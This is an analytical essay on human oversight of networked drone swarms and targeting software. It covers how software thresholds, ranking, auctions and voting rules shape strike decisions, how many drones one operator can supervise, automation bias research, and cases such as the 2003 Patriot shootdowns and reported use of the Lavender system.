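Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, takes a more permissive view. He concludes that forces could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, provided that the forces follow steps like NATO's and that people make the critical decisions about when and how to use each weapon. On that view, a carefully considered standing order might count as the decision to strike.

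Those steps are hard to rely on when time is short. According to Ekelhof, NATO members found in the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State that they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. After that, staff react to whatever turns up, and targeting can become a game of "Whac-A-Mole". Networked drones are often used in those conditions. A brigade can't spend months studying a launcher that may drive off in ten minutes. It must either fit the checks into those ten minutes or make some of them in advance, as settings in the software.

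### Choices that take effect before anyone looks

The definition of a target is one of those settings. *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), gives the example of ordering a swarm to fly to an area, look for "red things" and form a protective boundary around them. A programmer has to specify beforehand what counts as a red thing. In an armed system, the equivalent is a list of target classes and the pictures developers used to train the software to recognise them. If the pictures labelled "rocket launcher" include a few crane lorries, the software may flag crane lorries as rocket launchers all along the front, and the commander has no way of knowing why.

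The confidence threshold comes next. The software in the orchard gave the launcher a score of 0.87. If the analyst had set the threshold at 0.90, the launcher would not have appeared on anyone's list, and no one could have approved or refused a strike on it. At 0.50, it would have appeared among many tractors and generators, and the analyst would have had less time to review each one.

Rules of engagement determine who decides the remaining cases. Suppose the brigade's rules let its own commander approve strikes more than 100 metres from an inhabited building and require a higher headquarters to approve anything closer. The farmhouse is 150 metres away, so the brigade commander decides. If the limit were 200 metres, an officer at the higher headquarters would decide, probably with more time and more legal advisers.

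Ranking is easier to overlook because every target stays on the list. In an invented example, the software multiplies each target's military value by its confidence score. A launcher with a value of 10 and a confidence of 0.87 scores 8.7, while a mortar position with a value of 9 and a confidence of 0.95 scores 8.55, so the launcher appears at the top of the screen. If a staff officer had set the value for mortars at 9.5 a month earlier, the mortar would have scored about 9.0 and appeared first. The order makes no difference on a quiet night, when the commander considers both targets. But on a busy night the commander may get through only the top few entries, and the value entered a month earlier then determines which target a person looks at.

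Ekelhof argues that technology that determines what people see can be as influential as technology that releases weapons, and possibly more so. She describes an American project meant to spot mobile missile launchers and alert analysts whenever one moved from a harmless posture to a threatening one. Its developers first had to teach the program what "normal" looks like. An analyst who receives only the alerts in effect accepts that definition for every launcher that doesn't trigger one.

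Much of the data also went unseen when people did the filtering. Ekelhof reports that American analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the data they received, and that following one drone's video feed took at least three technicians. The rest went unseen because there weren't enough people to watch it, not because anyone had judged it unimportant. A filter that a commander can inspect and adjust may well be better than relying on exhausted analysts. But an officer on shift can rarely tell what a filter removed, which makes its gaps harder to notice than an unattended screen.

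Each of these choices limits the ones after it, and the final approval comes last. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, found that people still take part in using air defence systems, loitering munitions and targeting software, for example by authorising specific attacks. However, the complexity of the task, its speed and the number of linked systems they oversee reduce the quality of their control. With air defences, an operator often has only a couple of seconds to decide. An approval given under those conditions shows that someone could have objected, but it is weak evidence of who chose the target.

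### How drones divide the work

When a commander has approved several targets and several drones are in the air, something has to match drones to targets. A central planner can do this by collecting every drone's position, calculating the best plan and sending out orders. *CC-OPI* (2026), a paper on allocating tasks within drone swarms, explains that researchers have moved away from this approach because it scales poorly and makes the whole group depend on one node. The usual alternative is an auction among the drones.

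Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, describe a simple way for robots to divide targets among themselves by bidding, without a dispatcher. Each robot calculates its own bid for every target, and in their simulations closer targets get higher bids. It picks the best target for which its bid beats the highest one it knows of, records its claim in a table and sends the change to the others. A robot that receives a higher bid for the same target updates its table, gives up the target and bids on another. A fixed rule settles ties. After a few rounds the tables should agree, with one robot assigned to each target. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch (2026)*, a survey of dispatch methods for drones, lists other factors that can go into a bid, including remaining energy, deadlines, risk and the reward attached to a task.

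Choosing which drone carries out a strike is often a matter of logistics. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a simple case in which a person decides which target to attack and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm selects which of its drones to send based on distance and payload. The person has made the most important choice, although the selected drone's warhead and line of approach can still affect anyone nearby.

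When there are fewer drones than targets, an auction also determines which targets are attacked. In another invented case, the brigade's commander has approved attacks on three vehicles, and two drones are available. The software gives the launcher a value of 10, a command vehicle 8 and a fuel truck 5. A drone's bid for a target is the target's value minus the drone's distance from it in kilometres. Drone A is 3 kilometres from the launcher, 6 from the command vehicle and 2 from the fuel truck, so it bids 7, 2 and 3. Drone B is a kilometre closer to each and bids 8, 3 and 4. Both bid highest on the launcher. B wins it with 8, and A takes the target of its next highest bid, the fuel truck.

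The command vehicle escapes, though the commander valued it more than the truck. If the programmer had counted each kilometre as half a point, A would have bid 5 for the command vehicle and 4 for the truck, and would have attacked the command vehicle instead. The commander approved all three attacks, so either result was authorised. But the weight given to distance determined which crew was attacked, and the commander may not know about it.

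An army also has to choose whether its drones should finish soonest or travel the least in total, because the same method may not do both. Lott and Honary compared six methods for sending four simulated robots to ten known targets, under 25 different communication conditions. When messages were being lost, the method that kept the longest route shortest, and so finished roughly soonest, was not the one with the least total travel. Earlier work that they cite also found that lost messages could leave a target with two robots or with none. In their simulation a duplicate visit wastes a trip, but over the orchard it could put a second warhead near the farmhouse. The researchers supplied the targets in all of these experiments, so none of them tested whether a target was the right one.

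Real systems can blur that distinction. The best-documented Ukrainian example comes from Swarmer, a software company. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), citing a Wall Street Journal report, gives the usual group size as three drones, though some units use up to eight and tests have used 25. Swarmer's Serhii Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that linked drones can exchange targets and choose the appropriate payload while human pilots supervise.

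Accounts differ on what the supervisor chooses. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a person marks the area and authorises the attack, and the drones decide which of them will strike a Russian position and when. Forces News, a British military outlet, reports that after a person approves the strike, the drones in the first wave identify and acquire their individual targets. If the operator has already picked the position, the software divides up the work, as in an auction. But the software chooses the targets if the operator approves only an area, and the group would then meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Both accounts could be true of different missions, or different settings of the same product.

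### From several drones to one decision

A composition rule turns readings or decisions from several drones into one group action. An auction, for example, settles which drone acts. Burak Oktenli, who writes on the governance of autonomous systems, described three patterns in a July 2026 article for the Lieber Institute at West Point. He argues that when somebody later asks who decided, the answer will be different for each pattern.

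In one pattern, a small group attacks only when every member's own targeting threshold is met. Oktenli's example is the small Ukrainian drone team of the early war, in which people gave the confirmations and left a record, so an investigator can review them one by one. The rule alone doesn't guarantee this advantage, which depends on people giving the confirmations. If each threshold is a number in a drone's software, the confirmations are calculations, and the human decision lies with whoever set the number and whoever launched the group.

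In another pattern, a large operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, and the planners expect to lose many on the way. The clearest human decision comes at the start, when a commander decides what to attack, when, and with how many drones. Oktenli worries that no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation respected the law. A person could still approve each drone's target, but this criterion for success doesn't require it, and a force with hundreds of drones in the air would have a strong reason to skip that step.

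In Oktenli's remaining pattern, a leader drone coordinates and the others follow. Analysts have often described Russian long-range strike packages this way. The human decision is easiest to find in this pattern, since it lies with the person who set the leader's parameters or, if the link holds, approved its target. That person also needs to understand what the followers will do once the leader commits. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe designs in which, if the enemy destroys the controlling drone, the one with the lowest tail number or the highest altitude takes over. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the approval given to the first leader also applies to its replacement.

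Oktenli says all three patterns are apparent in Ukraine, but this may be an overstatement. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute, says that forces there have not used swarms on any meaningful scale. It describes current technology as one operator running many platforms. The Swarmer missions are evidence of some swarm use, but they usually involve three drones. The patterns are more useful as a guide to design choices than as a description of what forces now use.

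The choice of rule also affects how often a group attacks the wrong target. In an invented example, five drones look at the same harmless lorry, and each has a 0.05 probability of mistaking it for a rocket launcher. Assume first that their errors are independent, so that one drone's mistake makes another's no more likely.

If all five must agree, the group is wrong only when every drone is wrong, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. If the group acts on a three-of-five vote, at least three must be wrong. There are ten ways to pick three mistaken drones out of five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the probability is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.0012. If a leader decides, the other four don't affect the decision, so the probability stays at 0.05.

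Shared data could also mislead all five at once, which would make every rule fail. If the probability of this is 0.02 and the earlier odds apply the rest of the time, each rule's total probability of failure is 0.02 + 0.98 × its earlier figure.

| Rule | Errors independent | With a 0.02 chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.0000003 | 0.020 |
| Three of five must agree | 0.0012 | 0.021 |
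| The leader decides | 0.05 | 0.069 |

The vote is an added case, separate from Oktenli's arrival-counting pattern. A vote depends on how many drones agree on what the object is, while arrival counting only tracks how many get there and doesn't show whether the target was right. Arrival counting can also come with a much higher risk of a mistaken attack. If five drones each meet a different harmless lorry, and each acts alone with a 0.05 chance of attacking, the probability that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23, before accounting for any errors the drones share.

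With independent errors, the leader rule is 160,000 times as likely to produce a false attack as the unanimity rule. The small shared risk cuts that to about three and a half times, and makes a false attack almost as likely under unanimity as under a vote. Adding more drones to the original five would not help, because the extra drones would be wrong on the same occasions.

Drones in the same network are likely to make the same errors. Drones of one model typically run the same recognition software, trained on the same pictures, so a lorry that fools one at a certain angle may well fool the rest. If they also take a target's position from the same map entry, an analyst's typing mistake reaches all of them, as does an enemy's corruption of that entry. Five matching labels are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem to a supervisor, and a manufacturer who reports that five drones "independently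 confirmed" a target should have to show that they were independent.

Requiring all five drones to agree also means missing more real targets. If each drone recognises a real launcher 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five will recognise it only 59 percent of the time, while at least three will do so about 99 percent of the time. A unit that keeps missing real launchers will want to lower each drone's threshold, which increases false alarms again. Relying on a leader makes oversight simpler, because a person has one reading to check instead of five. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also rate central control as more predictable than looser arrangements, but less resilient, since losing the controller can cripple the group.

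Oktenli says that engineers and commanders fix the composition rule at design time, and that a commander can't later find a human decision that the design never required. The second claim holds, but the first is a little too strong. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that one swarm can combine several methods, and that in some designs an operator can switch behaviours mid-mission. The design determines which rules are available, but someone may choose among them during the mission. A record of which rule was running, and who selected it, would then be as useful as a record of the final order.

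### Should command software count as a weapon?

The rules for autonomous weapons mostly concern the drone, which seems odd if so much of the decision happens in software on the ground. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make this argument in the CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy*. They point out that people read the American definition as a definition of munitions, even though it depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Bondar and Mande would extend it to any agent that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one.

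The same paper urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now and to put AI at the core of its command software. But it argues that a definition that covers only the munition leaves the layer where the choice happens outside the system of testing and accountability. It also cites the White House memorandum of June 2026, which ordered the review of the Pentagon's directive and requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems themselves, not just the weapons those systems direct.

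A program at a command post might pick out a launcher under a standing rule and send its coordinates to an attack drone, which flies to whatever coordinates it receives. An official who examined the two separately could pass the drone as a simple guided weapon, because it doesn't select targets, and the program as office software, because it carries no warhead. Together, however, they select and engage a target without human intervention. A manufacturer could divide the functions this way without intending to avoid the rules, just because different teams build drones and software.

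The existing directive partly addresses this. A drone that attacks targets chosen by a program doesn't qualify as semi-autonomous, because no operator selected them. But this rule only classifies the drone and leaves open whether anyone must test the program to the standard required of a weapon.

The proposal's breadth is a problem. Bondar and Mande say it would bring within the directive any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Much ordinary software contributes to a kill. Ekelhof mentions two programs that staff use in planning attacks: the Capability Analysis Tool, which estimates a weapon's effectiveness, and DCiDE, which estimates collateral damage. A program that keeps drones from jamming one another's radios also contributes, and a route planner arguably does too. Bondar and Mande might answer that a tool that only calculates is not an "agent",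 but they don't define the word.

Counting almost everything at a command post as an autonomous weapon would do harm. Reviewers would spend their time on calculation tools, and commanders could no longer use the label to identify which programs need watching. Units might also put off updating a collateral-damage program because each new version would need approval as a weapon, even though better estimates protect civilians.

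Their formal definition is much better than their description of what it covers. It excludes DCiDE, which can't select and engage targets. Judging by Delta's known functions, it would exclude Delta too, because people choose the targets and order the attacks. The word "capable" is a problem, because a program might be able to run from detection to launch by itself but have an approval step that an administrator can switch off. Read literally, the definition would cover that program even while a person approves every strike. Anduril's Altius drone raises the same problem. The article in Just Security favours updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than overhauling them, and notes that AI agents that plan and carry out several steps don't fit clearly into them.

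Assessing the software, the drones and their current permissions together would solve most of this problem. Reviewers would check whether a target can pass from detection to attack without a person choosing it. If it can, the software is part of an autonomous weapon and needs the same scrutiny as the drone. Changing a permission would then count as changing the weapon, which is inconvenient but reflects how the system works in practice.

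Even that test would miss much of what worries Ekelhof. A commander who approves a launcher after eight seconds has formally chosen it, and the software that filtered, labelled and ranked it still counts as a planning tool. Calling the software a weapon would not give the commander more time. However the software is defined, a more useful requirement would be to have analysts search a sample of the raw video for targets and civilians that never reached the screen.

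Under the definition, the ranking program would become part of a weapon on the night the brigade adopted its standing rule, when the commander stopped approving launchers one at a time. It would become a planning tool again when individual approvals resumed.

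## Can people supervise many drones and still catch the machine's mistakes?

As long as the brigade at the river crossing approves launchers one at a time, someone must spend time on every proposed target. Armed forces want networked drones partly to save staff time, since an FPV attack occupies three to six people. There is good evidence that one person can direct a large group of drones, but much less that the same person would notice when the software had labelled a crane lorry as a rocket launcher.

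### How many drones can one person manage?

Fan-out is the number of drones one operator can manage at an acceptable level of performance. A common formula for it is

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave a drone alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time (IT) is how long the drone then needs the operator's attention. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones, because the operator can give 15 seconds to each of four others while the first flies alone.

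Five drones at 15 seconds each take up the operator's whole 75-second cycle, which leaves no time to answer the radio or take a second look at a strange image.

The formula also assumes that only one drone needs help at a time. Several may need it at once, for example if a gust of wind pushes them all off course, and some then have to wait. An operator who returns to a drone after a minute away also has to work out where it is and what it has been doing. A more realistic version adds these delays to the interaction time. If the operator needs five seconds to catch up with each drone, fan-out falls to 60/20 + 1 = 4. If each drone also waits ten seconds on average, it falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

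Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that the limit varies too much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour for a universal number to be practical. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) cites findings that people perform worse under very low workload as well as very high, and that interruptions and frequent task switching add to the load.

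The bigger problem for oversight is that fan-out rises when the operator looks at each drone for less time. If the interaction time is cut to 7.5 seconds, the original formula gives nine drones. The result is the same whether a clearer display saved the time or the operator stopped checking properly. A company that advertises a high fan-out should therefore have to report how many of the software's mistakes its operators caught while managing that many drones.

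Newer software also changes what the operator spends time on. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that produced search routes for up to five drones from one typed sentence, so giving orders to five took no more work than giving orders to one. The operator still has to check the routes before launch and the pictures that the drones report afterwards. Even a system that finds the right place in most missions may produce dozens of pictures to inspect. For this kind of work, the number of items waiting for review is a more useful measure than the number of drones.

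### When proposals arrive faster than people can check them

Suppose 20 drones each propose a target every ten minutes. That makes 120 proposals an hour, or one every 30 seconds on average. If a proper review takes 45 seconds, an hour's proposals take 90 minutes to review. One operator can review 80 in an hour, leaving 40 waiting, so a proposal that arrives at the end of the first hour waits half an hour. A launcher that drives off after ten minutes will be gone before the operator reviews it.

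With reviews of 20 seconds, the same proposals take 40 minutes, and the operator is busy two thirds of the time. Some proposals still have to wait because they don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and every review takes exactly 20 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 20 seconds before review. If reviews take 27 seconds, the operator is busy 90 percent of the time and the average wait rises to about two minutes. A commander who plans to keep the operator fully occupied should therefore expect long delays or hurried reviews.

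Operators who hurry their reviews miss more mistakes. In a hypothetical example, one proposal in ten is wrong, and a 45-second review catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, while a 20-second review catches half. The operator approves every correct proposal in either case.

| In one hour | 20-second reviews | 45-second reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 120 | 80 |
| Real targets approved | 108 | 72 |
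| Wrong targets approved | 6 | 1.6 |
| Wrong targets as a share of approvals | 5.3% | 2.2% |

The faster operator approves 36 more real targets and about four more wrong ones. Someone whose town those launchers are shelling could reasonably prefer the faster operator, while someone who lives beside the orchard could reasonably prefer the slower one. The choice also depends on what the wrong targets are likely to be, since attacking an empty wreck wastes a drone, while attacking an ambulance kills people.

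The brigade could avoid the choice by adding a second operator, but it would need another trained person on every shift. Two operators who share the queue can give every proposal 45 seconds and still be idle a quarter of the time, and they would approve only 2.4 wrong targets an hour. The brigade could instead raise the software's confidence threshold until only half as many proposals arrive. One operator could review those properly, but some real launchers would never reach the screen.

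### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence on large swarms comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes. Their data come from the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell where the US Army trains.

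The commander worked indoors, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature model of the town with the drones and ground robots moving through it. To search a building, the commander selected it and a "surveil" tactic. A dispatcher program could then pick suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. The commander could also launch prepared mission plans that sent out dozens of robots at once. In an Oregon State University account, Julie Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

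The researchers collected data during twelve shifts. Eight took place in the mock town, and rain forced the other four into a hotel conference room, with simulated robots only. On the main days the team had between 81 and 93 physical robots, plus at least 30 simulated ones. The figure of 100 is the number of different robots a commander used in a shift. On the day distinguished visitors watched, the commander sent out 74 physical robots in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 after the team added simulated ones. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so the drones kept returning for new ones.

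To measure workload, the team fitted the commander with a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Every five seconds an algorithm turned the readings into a score. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload and scores of 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue.

Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3 percent) showed overload and none showed underload. The overload came in bursts. During the visitors' 35 minutes, when the commander was trying to keep as many robots as possible moving, 16 percent of the scores showed overload. The longest unbroken stretch, four and a quarter minutes, came the next day, when communications kept failing and the team was restarting the system with just 30 simulated vehicles.

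The number of robots therefore seems to have mattered less than whether the software was working. One commander felt "red lined" when the software stopped assigning robots reliably and the commander had to select every vehicle by hand. In one early shift, this included picking simulated drones out of a staging area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The same commander recalled "flying blind" when tasking robots whose reported positions were at least half a minute old.

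The workload scores are less exact than they look. Directing a swarm from a headset is mostly visual work, but the team couldn't fit an eye tracker inside the headset and instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. The noise meter broke down on every shift, and stress appears to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. The results also can't be used to predict how an average soldier would do, because there were only two commanders. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project for four years and used the interface for several hours a week. Although one person commanded the swarm, a sizeable crew swapped batteries, ran the dispatcher and kept watch for safety.

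For lethal decisions, the exercise's omissions matter more. The "hostiles" and "non-combatants" were printed square codes on walls and boxes. A drone's camera read each code, and the system looked up its meaning in a table. Robots then "neutralised" hostiles by Bluetooth signal. The commander never had to decide whether a man in a doorway was holding a rifle or a broom, or whether an attack would do too much harm to people nearby. Adams and colleagues also did not measure how often commanders overlooked the software's mistakes. They acknowledge that real image recognition, with false identifications and confidence scores to interpret, could increase the workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and bandwidth was limited.

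*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a system that another OFFSET team tested at five urban training ranges over four years. It uses the final exercise to examine whether one operator could command an even larger swarm, of more than 150 vehicles. Together, the two projects are strong evidence that a trained person can send a large swarm where it needs to go, at least when the software is reliable. Neither project used targets that a person could misjudge in a way that would matter for a strike.

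### What do newer experiments measure?

Laboratory studies can test noticing on its own, though usually with very simple tasks. Hunt and colleagues recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

Swarms shrink when drones crash and grow when reinforcements arrive. To see how such changes affect the people watching, the researchers had 16 people in the first study view swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between clips. The changes had little effect on accuracy, but they did affect reported workload. People tended to report a higher workload when a swarm had just shrunk to a given size than when it had stayed at that size, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. When the swarm had just grown to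 that size, the reported workload was usually the same or lower.

Another 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with larger changes in swarm size. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones and rose when it shrank by eight. Participants described large increases as stressful or disorienting. A supervisor whose group suddenly doubles may miss more in the minutes that follow, which would be a reason to add drones gradually. The support for this is modest because the participants weren't drone operators, the clips lasted seconds, and, as the researchers point out, software can do most monitoring of this kind. People would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with unexpected problems.

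An older simulation used a task closer to searching for targets. Participants supervising eight robots detected significantly fewer targets than those supervising four, and reported a higher workload. People with better spatial ability detected more targets. These results suggest that the limit is well below a hundred robots when the operator has to look for the targets, and that it may be worth selecting operators carefully.

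*FleetScape* (2026) describes a test of a mixed-reality display for supervising a drone fleet, with licensed and amateur drone pilots among the early participants. The pilots had to keep the fleet safe while it inspected buildings. The experimenters occasionally froze the simulation and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped working automatically. This is a good way to detect lost awareness, because an operator can feel in control and still give the wrong answer. In the simulation, the chance of a satellite-navigation error rose in proportion to fleet size. If real faults behave the same way, doubling the fleet doubles the interruptions, even if one command can direct all the drones.

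The test of *UAV-SwarmAgent* included no human participants, but the software made two kinds of mistakes that a supervisor would need to catch. Some of the pictures it reported were false alarms, which an attentive person could reject. In six missions, a drone flew over the incident it was looking for and the software didn't report it. A person who sees only the reports can't catch that mistake. The paper's first question for a study with users is whether operators catch such errors, and at what workload. Research on swarm interfaces still had no good answer in late 2026.

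### Why do people accept wrong answers?

Even an operator who has time to question the software may not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make people act on a wrong recommendation, such as a label that identifies a crane lorry as a launcher. It can also make them miss something the software didn't flag, such as an ambulance on the track beside the orchard.

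In one pair of laboratory experiments on a supervision task, automated aids improved performance and lowered workload compared with manual control. But people who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual control, and participants showed signs of complacency and automation bias regardless of the degree of automation.

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies how people supervise automated systems, has examined this problem in missile strikes. In Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues' *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*, participants matched missiles to missions under a set of constraints and could ask software for help. The researchers expected people who were short of time to rely on the software more. Participants did use it significantly more often, but the researchers found no statistically significant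 change in how they solved the problem. The result may not apply to a command post, where the software sends recommendations unasked and people have to make an effort to resist them. An earlier test of an aid for redirecting Tomahawk missiles pointed to a risk of automation bias and found that more automation didn't necessarily improve controllers' performance.

The largest experiment in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some or all of the aircraft's features hidden.

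In most rounds a "team member" then offered an identification, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. Participants switched in 23 percent of rounds with advice. They were more likely to switch when the pictures were harder and when the adviser was fully trained. After AI advice, participants who had got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got none right.

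Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in what people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25 percent for people further up the scale, and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

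That reading is plausible, but switching isn't the same as automation bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than a coin toss, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The accuracy results are more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of consequential switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. The effects were also small, with all the factors in the main statistical models together explaining no more than about 2 percent of the variation in switching.

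Two features of the study limit what it can show about a command post. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst at the brigade sees the software's label first. The participants' mistakes also couldn't kill anyone. Horowitz and Kahn defend the use of ordinary adults by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. That may hold for a first look at a picture, but it is less convincing for people who have months of training and a commander waiting for an answer. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed officers at American war colleges about their trust in military AI, but their answers don't show how many wrong labels they would catch on a night shift.

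### Two cases from war

American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March one battery hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its crew of two. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of simultaneous human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made the failures worse.

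According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the crew believed a weapon was coming at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The crew decided to fire, so a human was in the loop.

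John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, wrote in a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that armed forces already have a fair amount of experience with near-autonomous air defence, and that this experience "has not all been positive". Bode explains that as designers automated air defences, they turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, who have little to do until they must suddenly act. The systems also became harder to understand, so operators were more likely to misread what the systems were doing. She draws on the two Patriot incidents and on the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020.

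The Patriot cases show that trained soldiers can approve a wrong target when a system presents the identification as reliable and little time remains. They can't show how often this happens, since nobody counts the times a crew correctly held fire. The comparison also fits some drone missions better than others. A Patriot crew may die if it waits too long, whereas a brigade watching a launcher across a river can often wait for a second image, unless the launcher is about to fire. If drone operators still have only seconds to decide, the reason may be how their commanders organised the work.

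Officers using Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, did not face a time limit set by the enemy. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war in Gaza. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. According to the investigation, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 percent of them correct, and then allowed wide use of the list. If the full list of 37,000 was equally accurate, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

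The Israel Defense Forces denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. They also said their directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own restrictions.

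The army and the officers disagree about what Lavender is. Their accounts of the reviews conflict less directly, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. An analyst can spend 20 seconds on a check that the army's rules describe as independent. The public can't verify the officers' figures or see any records that would show how long reviews usually took.

Lavender dealt with named people rather than vehicles in a video feed, and its link to drones is indirect. But if the officers' account is accurate, Lavender created the queue problem on a very large scale. The software could produce names much faster than analysts could investigate them, and analysts spent less time on each name. A brigade with enough drones could end up in the same position without anybody deciding that 20 seconds is enough.

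The number of reviewers matters as much as the number of targets. The American campaign against Iran had roughly 340 targets a day. One officer spending 20 seconds on each could have reviewed a day's targets in less than two hours. At 45 minutes each, the review would have taken 255 hours, or about 32 officers working eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could provide. An armed force that says it reviews its targets carefully should be able to say how many people reviewed them and how long they took.

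### What makes people better at checking?

Training helps people catch some mistakes. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published an experiment on a simulated flight task in which the automated aids were sometimes wrong. Participants who had learned about automation bias were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the software, but they were no better at noticing events it had failed to report. For a drone network, this suggests that a course on automation bias might lead the analyst to question the launcher label but would do little to help them notice the unflagged ambulance.

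General familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for training on the system in use. Horowitz and Kahn's curve raises the possibility that a short introductory course could make people trust the software too much. But their survey compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show how the same people change as they learn. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends standards that test whether users understand a system's abilities and limits. It also compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft, and warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

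Better interfaces can reduce the work. One OFFSET commander said that tools the team added during the exercise made tactics easier to specify and the situation easier to follow. *UAV-SwarmAgent* proposes combining neighbouring pictures into a single report, ranking the reports, and letting the operator adjust the threshold. Combining pictures seems to have almost no downside, since an analyst learns little from seeing the same lorry eight times. Ranking is riskier because it directs attention towards whatever the software already rates as likely.

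Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that an early choice about which alerts to show can become a standard procedure, which staff then learn as the normal way to work. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, treats the interface as an ethical matter and asks designers of military software to consider how it affects accountability. Those designers are partly responsible for addressing who takes the blame when an operator accepts bad advice.

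Horowitz and Kahn's experiment contains another possible remedy, although they didn't test it as one. An analyst could label the object before seeing the software's label. A disagreement would then be a reason to look more closely, and commanders would have a record of how often the two differ. This takes longer, and in the queue example the extra seconds would leave less time for other items. A brigade might use the method only for targets near houses, or for a random sample.

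Adding a second reviewer may not help catch the software's mistakes. Skitka and colleagues also tested people working alone against crews of two. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the software hadn't flagged and to follow wrong instructions that other information contradicted. Each member of a pair may assume that the other has checked, or both may trust the same screen.

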